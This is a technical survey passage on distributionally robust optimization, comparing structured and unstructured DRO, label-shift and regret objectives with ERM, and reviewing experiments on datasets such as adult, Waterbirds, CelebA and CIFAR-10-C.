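*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) considers every subpopulation of inputs that makes up at least a share α₀ of the data and keeps p(y|x) fixed. The worst-case risk is then the CVaR at level α₀ of the conditional risk, which is the expected loss at each input. The adversary can therefore weight inputs only by their loss averaged over label noise. If 10% of labels are wrong at random and a classifier is otherwise perfect, its unstructured CVaR at level 0.1 is 100%, but its conditional risk is 10% at every input, so the CVaR of that risk is also 10%.

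One example of the difference is a line through the origin, fitted with absolute loss. For 85% of the data, x is positive and y is x plus noise. For the other 15%, x is negative and y is |x| without noise. A slope of 1 is right for the majority, where its average loss of about 0.80 comes entirely from noise. Its average loss on the minority is 1. Unstructured DRO gives weight mostly to noisy points in the majority. If only the input distribution can shift, the weight goes to regions where the average loss is high, and the fitted line is flatter than ERM's. With a model that could represent |x|, ERM would be optimal under every such shift in the inputs.

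When no two training inputs are the same, assuming that only the inputs shift does not by itself restrict the weights on a sample. A weight for each input is then a weight for each example, so Theorem 1 applies again. Duchi and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to have several annotators label each input and average their labels to estimate the conditional risk. With m labels for each of n inputs, the error in the estimated worst-case risk is at most of order 1/√n or 1/√m, whichever is larger.

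Some structured-shift methods assume that the conditional risk changes smoothly with the input, so nearby inputs must get similar weights. In the dual problem, part of one example's loss can be moved to another, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them, and only the loss that remains above a threshold counts. This makes a single large loss among small ones easier to spread out than a whole region of large losses.

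In high dimensions, few inputs are near each other. Duchi and colleagues prove a convergence rate that is at best n^(−1/(d+1)) for d-dimensional inputs. With ten dimensions, halving the bound therefore takes 2,048 times as many examples. They conjecture that the bound is too pessimistic and report much better behaviour in simulations.

If p(y|x) does shift, the guarantee fails. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime, where income and location affect the outcome but are missing from the data. Their extension lets the user set a limit on how much such hidden factors can change the conditional risk. When the limit is zero, the extension is the same as the original method, and as the limit grows, it approaches unstructured DRO.

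They also let the user shift only some of the inputs, such as geographic location, and keep the distribution of everything else fixed given those inputs. If the model does not see the location, this resembles latent-group DRO, and p(y|x) can change.

### Shifts in label proportions with many classes

*Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2020) applies the label-proportion idea to image classifiers with up to 1,000 classes. It keeps p(x|y) fixed and allows any label distribution within a Kullback-Leibler radius r of the training one. A network with an average error of 24% on ImageNet photographs had errors as high as about 80% on some classes, so a shift towards those classes could raise its average error sharply. With an infinite radius, the worst-case loss is the largest class loss. Capping each class's share at 1/k instead makes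 it the average of the k largest class losses.

The usual way to handle label shift is to estimate the new class proportions from unlabelled test data and retrain. Zhang and colleagues want one classifier that works across many environments, such as those a car's camera records as the car crosses a city, and when no test data are available. Their algorithm alternates between two updates. The model takes an ordinary gradient step in which each example has weight π(y)/p(y), where π is the adversary's label distribution. The adversary then multiplies the share of each class by an exponential of its loss and, if π has moved outside the radius, pulls it back towards the training proportions. This update takes little computation because it avoids an exact projection onto the ball.

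They clip the class losses and keep π away from zero, because noise in a small batch can otherwise change π sharply. In their experiments a radius of 0.1 worked best, and larger radii made training less stable.

The assumption fails if a class changes in appearance, for example when a new scanner makes sick patients' images look different. The method then protects against a shift in proportions, which may not be the main problem.

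If every image has exactly one correct label, the input determines the label and therefore the group. Reweighting the classes then leaves p(y|x) unchanged, and an unrestricted model with unlimited data gains nothing. Photographs of clearly distinct objects come close to this case, so any benefit there has to come from the limits of the network, the sample or the training procedure. In the example with the two normal distributions, by contrast, the classes overlap, so reweighting them changes p(y|x).

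### Adversaries with limited capacity

*Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) replaces the ball with a family of neural generative models. A second network models the worst-case distribution and trains against the classifier, so the method needs no groups. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis that includes the same work, reports that a toxicity detector trained this way without group labels was more robust to changes in demographic groups. The thesis also uses the adversaries learned in training to judge which of two models is more robust. Unlike the unstructured worst-case error, this comparison does not reduce to accuracy.

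The adversary doesn't need to generate realistic examples, because only the ratio q/p enters the objective. *Modeling the Second Player* suggests modelling the ratio directly where good generative models are unavailable. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) does this, limiting the adversary to a parametric family of ratios. The classifier then trains on the original examples, weighted by the ratio model. Like an f-divergence ball, this family excludes distributions that give positive probability to inputs with zero probability in training.

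Several of the earlier structures are special cases of a ratio model. A ratio that depends only on the label gives label shift, and one that depends only on the site gives the hospital's group weights. A ratio that depends on the input but not the label can only produce covariate shifts, so an unrestricted classifier would gain nothing from training against them. A ratio that depends on both can change p(y|x), and if the model is flexible enough to give every training example its own weight, DRO with the 0-1 loss ranks classifiers in the same order as ERM.

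The structure here comes from the design of the ratio model. With a list of groups, a user can check whether the expected shift is included, but it is hard to list the shifts that a neural network can represent or to tell whether training found the worst of them. If the family leaves out the real shift, a low worst-case loss against the learned adversary does not show that the classifier will do well under that shift.

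### Choosing the structure by validation

Hanselle and colleagues treat the structure as one of several settings to tune. They apply the Kullback-Leibler objective to cells of each training batch, so one cell per example gives unstructured DRO and one cell per known group gives structured DRO. Reversing the sign of λ gives an optimistic version that lowers the weight of high losses, which suits a user who believes the worst examples are errors in the training data. The pessimistic version suits a user who expects harder cases in future.

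Other robust methods can also coincide with ERM. Mixup, which trains on weighted averages of pairs of examples, has the same minimizer as ERM for a linear model with squared loss, because it adds a penalty on the average error, which is already zero at the ERM solution. Datasets can be constructed where the two minimizers differ when the loss is logistic or the model is quadratic in the input. Label smoothing, which moves the training labels away from the extremes, multiplies the least-squares coefficients by a constant between 0 and 1. With labels of +1 and −1, this shrinks every score by the same factor and leaves the decisions unchanged.

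In this approach, the structure comes from the validation data, so the result depends on whether those data resemble future data. If they have the same distribution as the training data and the user measures average accuracy, nothing in the search favours protection against a shift. Hanselle and colleagues find that the preferred method changes with the task, the metric and the validation data.

### Regret in place of risk

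Structured DRO can also focus on a group because that group is hard for every model. An alternative is to minimize the worst-case regret. A model's regret under q is its risk under q minus the lowest risk any model in the class can reach under q. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2007 classifier of this kind, which Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro designed for uncertain class proportions. Agarwal and Zhang proposed the criterion for distribution shift in 2022.

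In the label-proportion example with δ = 0.5, the share of healthy patients can be anywhere from 0% to 31%. The regret is largest at one end of this range, because the model's risk is linear in the share and the best achievable risk is concave in it.

| Threshold | Error at 0% healthy | At 10% | At 31% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each mix | 0% | 7.0% | 14.1% | 0 |
| −1.10 (ERM) | 1.8% | 7.0% | 18.1% | 4.0 points |
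| −0.95 (minimax regret) | 2.6% | 7.1% | 16.7% | 2.6 points |
| −0.40 (structured DRO) | 8.2% | 10.1% | 14.1% | 8.2 points |

Structured DRO does best at 31%, but its largest regret is twice that of ERM because it does badly on mixes that are easy to classify. Minimizing the regret lowers training accuracy by only 0.1 points and closes about a third of the gap between ERM and DRO at 31%.

Regret matters most when the groups have different amounts of label noise. In the earlier example of a single threshold for two sites, suppose the city cut-off is 0.4, the rural cut-off is 0.6, 30% of the rural labels are wrong at random, and the ball includes every mix of the two sites. The rural error is at least 30% at any threshold, while the city error is at most 20% for thresholds between the two cut-offs. The rural site therefore has the higher error throughout that range, and DRO uses a threshold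 of 0.6. This lowers the rural error from ERM's 38% to 30%, but raises the city error from 0% to 20%. A threshold of 0.457 gives both sites the same regret, 5.7 points, with errors of 5.7% in the city and 35.7% at the rural site.

This is a case of the calibrated DRO of Słowik and Bottou, with each site's lowest achievable error as the constant to subtract. The user can estimate these constants by training a separate model for each site, but a site with little data gives a noisy estimate, and a model that overfits makes the site look easier than it is. Minimizing the regret also does not fix a badly chosen set of shifts. If only the inputs can shift and the model is unrestricted, the Bayes classifier has zero regret under every allowed distribution, and ERM already finds it.

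## Experiments comparing ordinary, robust and structured training

Hu and colleagues tested their remedy by training models with ERM, unstructured DRO and structured DRO on the same eight datasets. Their 2018 models are small by current standards, but all three methods used the same model class and loss, so the results differ mainly because of the objective.

### Eight datasets and three objectives

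Six of the eight datasets came from the public UCI repository. The other two were MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and 20 Newsgroups, which contains online posts. The datasets range from 748 examples (blood) to 70,000 (MNIST). Every model was linear with a softmax output and minimized cross-entropy plus a ridge penalty, whose strength Hu and colleagues chose by five-fold cross-validation. Both robust methods used a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.5, and every reported number is an average over 50 random splits into training and test data.

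The structured method needs groups, which are the labels in one version of the experiment and subclasses in the other. The datasets don't come with subclasses, so Hu and colleagues merged the original classes into new labels and kept the originals as subclasses. For MNIST, the task became telling odd digits from even ones, with the ten digits as subclasses. The 20 newsgroups were merged into seven topics. For two of the UCI datasets, satimage and letter, they sorted the classes by size and gave every other one the positive label, which makes the two new labels rather arbitrary.

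They measured each classifier's ordinary error and structured worst-case error on held-out data. The table shows results for six of the eight datasets, with labels as groups and errors in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary: ERM | Ordinary: unstructured | Ordinary: structured | Worst case: ERM | Worst case: unstructured | Worst case: structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
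| adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| phishing | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| mnist | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |

The results on the adult dataset are as expected from the theory. Unstructured DRO performs almost identically to ERM under both scores. Structured DRO reduces the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% but increases ordinary error by 3.4 percentage points.

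On Adult, the shift favours the structured classifier if the label mix moves at least a quarter of the way from the training mix to ERM's worst mix. Adult has two labels, so a classifier's error changes linearly with the label mix. ERM's error rises from 15.3% at the training mix to 30.4% at its worst mix, and it reaches 19.1% a quarter of the way there. The structured classifier's error never exceeds 19.1% inside the ball. If the mix moves in the opposite direction, ERM's lead grows.

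With label groups, structured DRO had a lower structured worst-case error than ERM on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was satimage, where its worst-case error was 39.6% against 39.5% for ERM and its ordinary error was seven points higher. Structured DRO did have a slightly lower structured worst-case cross-entropy loss on satimage (1.38 against 1.41), which was the training objective, but a gain that small need not carry over to the error rate. With Pearson's divergence at the same radius, structured DRO had the lower worst-case error on satimage, 32.0% against 33.7%. But Pearson's divergence also introduced a new exception on letter with subclass groups, where structured DRO had a worst-case error of 38.9% and ERM had 38.0%.

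With subclass groups and the Kullback-Leibler ball, structured DRO had the lowest worst-case error on all four datasets, but sometimes a much higher ordinary error. On the letter dataset, it lowered the worst-case error from 52.1% to 43.0% and raised the ordinary error from 17.5% to 34.2%. An image of a letter usually shows which letter it is, so the input nearly determines the subclass, and an unrestricted model would gain little from reweighting subclasses. Most of the gain here presumably comes from the limits of a linear model with 16 inputs.

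### Why unstructured training did worse than ERM

With the Kullback-Leibler ball, unstructured DRO had a higher average ordinary error than ERM on every dataset with both groupings, by between 0.1 points on adult and 10.5 points on letter with subclass groups. Under the structured score with label groups, it did better than ERM on blood and letter, matched it on adult and did worse on the other five. These results are what one would expect if robust training is ordinary training with a steeper loss in a restricted class, whereas the gaps would be zero if the two methods coincided exactly.

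Hu and colleagues suggest that the steeper loss made the method too sensitive to outliers. The logistic losses their appendix reports for the same experiment suggest a second cause. On blood and fourclass, the unstructured method's average and worst-case test losses were both 0.69, with no variation between splits to two decimals. That number is log 2, the ceiling described in "Proof for training losses when the model can represent the truth", where the robust model gives both labels a probability of 50% for every input. The same value appears on satimage and letter after their labels are merged into two.

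Near that ceiling, the scores are so close to zero that random variation in the sample decides their signs. The variation in error rates on blood is consistent with this: unstructured DRO's error had a standard deviation of 5.0 points across the splits, against 0.7 for ERM. On adult, which is just below the ceiling, the unstructured model had an average loss of 0.65, roughly what a model would get by always giving its chosen label a probability of 53%. ERM's loss was 0.33, yet the two models made the same number of mistakes. The unstructured model's scores shrank almost to zero, but nearly all the useful signs stayed the same.

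The Pearson results support this account. The Kullback-Leibler divergence never exceeds the Pearson divergence, so a Pearson ball lies inside the Kullback-Leibler ball of the same radius and gives the adversary a smaller set of distributions to choose from. With the Pearson divergence, the unstructured classifier's ordinary error was within 0.3 points of ERM's on six of the eight datasets with label groups. The largest gap was 1.6 points, on satimage.

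Poor optimization is unlikely to explain these results, because each method achieved the best or tied-for-best test cross-entropy on the objective it minimized. On the adult dataset, the worst-case loss was 0.69 for unstructured DRO, 1.28 for ERM and 1.42 for structured DRO. Unstructured DRO therefore reduced the worst-case loss as intended, but this did little to reduce classification errors.

### A method scored on its own assumed shift

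The evaluation favored structured DRO, which makes its results less impressive. Hu and colleagues trained it with a given set of groups, a given divergence and a radius of 0.5, then scored all three methods with the same groups, divergence and radius. ERM had none of this information, and Hu and colleagues say they expected structured DRO to win. The experiment does show that its advantage carries over from the training sample to new examples, which was not certain because the method estimates its group losses from limited data.

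It provides little evidence about other kinds of shift, and the appendix suggests that structured DRO can make a model more vulnerable to them. Its worst-case loss over the unstructured ball was higher than ERM's on adult, as noted above, and on letter (2.27 against 1.65). Its worst-case error rate over that ball must also be higher on adult, because Theorem 1 ties this rate to ordinary error. Applying the formula to the average ordinary error rates gives worst-case rates of about 59% for ERM and 64% for structured DRO.

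A fairer comparison for group DRO would be a simple method that uses the same group labels. Hanselle and colleagues ran such a comparison in 2026 on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The four combinations of bird and background have 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 training images. They trained a ResNet-50 image network, pretrained on a larger collection, for 300 epochs with three random seeds. They compared ERM with group DRO, with fixed weights that equalize the groups, and with partial versions of group DRO, in which the adversary shifts weight towards the worst group but doesn't put all of it there.

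| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.6% ± 1.3 | 91.0% |
| Fixed group weights | 80.6% ± 2.7 | 92.9% |
| Group DRO | 79.7% ± 0.8 | 93.1% |
| Best partial version | 82.4% ± 2.1 | 93.3% |

All the methods that used the groups beat ERM, so structured training with known groups does differ from ordinary training in a deep network. But Group DRO did no better than fixed weights. The group labels seem to account for most of the gain over ERM, and the search for a worst case adds little that can be detected with three seeds. The best partial version beat full Group DRO by 2.7 points, but Hanselle and colleagues found this difference to be within the variation between seeds (p = 0.14).

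The higher average accuracy is less surprising given that the Waterbirds test set has a different mix of groups from the training set. It also does not contradict the theorems on networks that fit every example, because those apply to the limit of unlimited training without regularization. This run stopped after 300 epochs and used weight decay and random changes to the images. The scoring has the same weakness as in 2018, since it uses the same groups as the training objective.

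### Hidden groups and outliers

The best case for using an unstructured ball is when nobody has labelled the groups. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested this on three classification tasks with known groups, but withheld the group labels from training. The datasets were COMPAS and CelebA, which the later boosting experiments also used, and CivilComments-Wilds, a set of online comments that may be toxic. The models were a two-layer network, a ResNet-18 and the language model BERT. The experiments compared ERM with CVaR and with DRO over a chi-square ball. The table gives average accuracy and accuracy on the worst known group, in percent.

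| | COMPAS: average | COMPAS: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group | CivilComments: average | CivilComments: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 | 68.8 | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 | 68.2 | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.9 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |

On CelebA, unstructured DRO clearly differs from ERM, with average accuracy 11 to 12 points lower and worst-group accuracy 12 to 14 points higher. On COMPAS, both robust methods are slightly worse than ERM on both measures. On CivilComments, their average accuracy is two or three points lower than ERM's, and the worst-group differences are smaller than the confidence intervals.

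On CelebA, the CVaR model did better than ERM on a particular group but had a higher worst-case 0-1 error, which is the 0-1 version of its own training objective. The best setting for CVaR was α = 0.1. By the formula for the 0-1 loss, ERM's error of 5% gives a worst-case error of 50% at that level, while the CVaR model's error of 17% gives the maximum of 100%. The formal guarantee does not explain the improvement on the group, because it covers only groups with at least a share α of the data, and the smallest of the 16 CelebA groups makes up only about 0.8%. The steeper loss must have happened to favour the right examples, as it did in Duchi and Namkoong's experiment with typewritten digits.

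Model selection probably helped too. For every method, Zhai and colleagues kept the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, and they chose α the same way. This strategy, which they call an oracle, requires group labels for the validation data. Across training epochs on CelebA, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 21.5 points for CVaR and 8.6 for ERM, and picking the best of 30 epochs helps the method whose accuracy varies more. They also tried to choose models without group labels, for instance by the lowest CVaR, but found no satisfactory rule. If that CVaR uses the 0-1 loss, the rule cannot solve the problem, because by Theorem 1 it just picks the most accurate model.

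Zhai and colleagues attribute DRO's instability to outliers, and tested this on COMPAS. Five times in all, they trained ERM and deleted the 200 training examples with the highest loss, removing 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the original data, both robust methods were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated from epoch to epoch even though their training and test losses fell steadily. On the reduced data, they were stable and accurate. *Contextures* (2025) reviews the same comparison and draws the same conclusion.

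I would not put much weight on the deletion test alone as evidence that outliers are to blame. The deleted examples are by construction the ones that ERM fits worst, so the remaining problem is easier, and ERM and DRO should agree on it anyway. A companion test is more convincing because it adds errors on purpose. After the cleaning, 20% of the labels were flipped at random, which hurt ERM slightly and both robust methods a lot. A theoretical reason is that, if each input has an 80% chance of its true label, an unrestricted CVaR model with α at 0.4 or below does best by predicting 50% for every input, which makes its decisions arbitrary.

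Their remedy, DORO, sorts each training batch by loss, discards the fraction ε with the highest losses and applies the robust objective to the rest. It raised worst-group accuracy for both objectives on all three datasets. The clearest gain was for CVaR on CelebA, from 66.4% to 72.2%. For chi-square DRO on CelebA, the gain was only 0.6 points, well inside the confidence intervals, and average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.2%. That fall contradicts the paper's summary that DORO improves both measures everywhere.

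The conclusion of Theorem 1 also holds for filtering. Under the 0-1 loss, the filter discards misclassified examples first, so a classifier with error rate p has an error rate of (p − ε)/(1 − ε) on the remaining examples, or zero if p is below ε. This rate rises with p, so the filtered objective ranks classifiers by accuracy, apart from ties. Filtering is also risky when a group is rare. At ε = 0.01, the value used in the stability tests, the filter discards more examples than the smallest CelebA group contains. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA peaked at ε = 0.005 and fell at larger values.

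### A language model as the adversary

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig replaced the ball with a learned adversary in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, and built a task to demonstrate it. They added "so," to the start of 95% of the negative film reviews and 5% of the positive ones in the training data. The addition doesn't affect the sentiment, but a classifier that relies only on it will be right on 95% of the training data. In the test data, half of the reviews in each class have the addition. The classifier is a small recurrent network, and the adversary is a transformer language model that assigns a probability to each review together with its label.

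The text of a review shows both its sentiment and whether it contains the addition, so the input determines the group and an unrestricted model would not need adversarial training. Any benefit from that training must arise because the network is small and the sample is finite.

The paper reports more robust models than comparable baselines on this task. Its method of choosing models matters as much for the question of when DRO and ERM coincide. Average validation loss would favour ERM, so Michel and colleagues save adversaries from different points in training, compute each candidate classifier's validation loss against all of them, and keep the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss. They discard any adversary whose estimated Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data exceeds log 10. This limit is loose, since it would let the share of reviews that break the pattern rise from 5% in the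 training data to about 88%.

This rule uses no group labels, but according to Zhai and colleagues, models chosen this way still do much worse than models chosen with group labels.

The choice of classifier is also somewhat circular. It relies on the same adversaries used in training, so it ignores any shift that the language model never found. The final test on the reviews avoids this problem because the test groups come from the construction of the dataset and the adversary never sees them.

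### Corrupted images and reward models in 2026

In the most recent direct comparison, Hanselle and colleagues ran several robust methods in the same training procedure and tried the same number of settings for each. One method, their form of unstructured DRO, reweights the individual examples in a batch using the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The image classifier was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and fog. The text experiment used a reward model, which predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. It was trained on pairs from conversations about being helpful and tested on pairs from conversations about being harmless. A frozen language model converted each conversation into numerical features, and only a small network on top of it was trained.

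The experiments compare several ways of choosing the settings. One uses validation data similar to the training data. For images, another uses types of corruption other than the one being tested, and a third uses held-out images with the same corruption as the test, which nobody could do in practice. The table gives test errors in percent.

| Task and data for choosing settings | ERM | Kullback-Leibler reweighting | Wasserstein DRO |
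|---|---|---|---|
| Images, clean validation data | 25.1 | 26.0 | 19.5 |
| Images, other corruptions | 25.1 | 25.3 | 16.7 |
| Images, same corruptions | 25.1 | 24.4 | 14.2 |
| Reward model, helpful pairs | 49.0 | 49.2 | 40.1 |
| Reward model, harmless pairs | 49.0 | 49.2 | 39.6 |

Reweighting stayed within a point of ERM in every row. In separate runs, ERM's error on the corrupted images varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so even the largest gap is modest.

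The probabilities changed more than the decisions did. With clean validation data, reweighting lowered expected calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 15.9% to 14.2% on the corrupted images and from 8.1% to 7.1% on the reward task. Kullback-Leibler DRO pulls the probabilities towards an even split, which helps an overconfident network.

Still, this agreement occurs at a small radius, where any loss would produce it. Hanselle and colleagues control the strength through the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would carry as much information as the weighted batch. After preliminary runs on validation data, they searched only the range in which a batch of 128 keeps an effective size between about 115 and 125. This corresponds to a Pearson divergence radius between 0.025 and 0.11, far below the 0.5 of the 2018 experiments.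 They dropped stronger settings because these did more harm than good on validation data, which suggests that unstructured DRO at a large radius would have done worse than ERM here as well. The search also covered the optimistic version of the objective. On the images, selection by validation loss chose the pessimistic version in all 16 combinations of methods that included reweighting. On the reward task, the optimistic version was chosen more often.

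The choice of test shift also worked against reweighting, because no weighting of clean training images can produce a foggy one. Wasserstein DRO can move toward such images, and it had the lowest error of any single method on the images. On the reward task, ERM had an error of 49% on the harmless pairs, barely better than chance, and giving more weight to difficult helpful pairs does not teach a model what makes an answer harmless. Adding random noise to the inputs reduced the error to 38.8%.

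Reweighting may still help when combined with other methods. In one full set of runs on the images, the error fell from 20.8% with Wasserstein DRO alone to 17.3% with reweighting added. However, each combination used its own best setting out of eight, so part of the drop may come from a different strength of Wasserstein DRO. Averaged over all the combinations, reweighting lowered the error on five of the 19 corruptions, raised it on four and had no clear effect on the rest.

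### What a gap in error rates can establish

Two classifiers with equal error rates can still make different decisions. On adult, ERM errs on 15.3% of people and unstructured DRO on 15.4%. The two could disagree on anywhere from 0.1% of people, if DRO makes all of ERM's mistakes, to 30.7%, if their mistakes never overlap. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the individual predictions, which are what Theorem 2 is about.

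The large gap on CelebA shows that at least one of the theorem's conditions failed for chi-square DRO: an unrestricted model, a known training distribution, or an optimizer that reaches the optimum. The results don't show which one, and since accuracy swung from epoch to epoch, all three remain possible. A small gap would be less informative, because a small radius or a strong penalty on the parameters can produce one even when the conditions fail.

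Experiments like these cannot test Theorem 1, which follows from arithmetic on the 0-1 loss. A model trained on cross-entropy that beats ERM on some group does not contradict it. Each experiment fixed the type of shift in advance by choosing its test data. Someone about to deploy a classifier does not know whether the coming shift will resemble a free reweighting of the old data, a change in the proportions of known groups, or neither.
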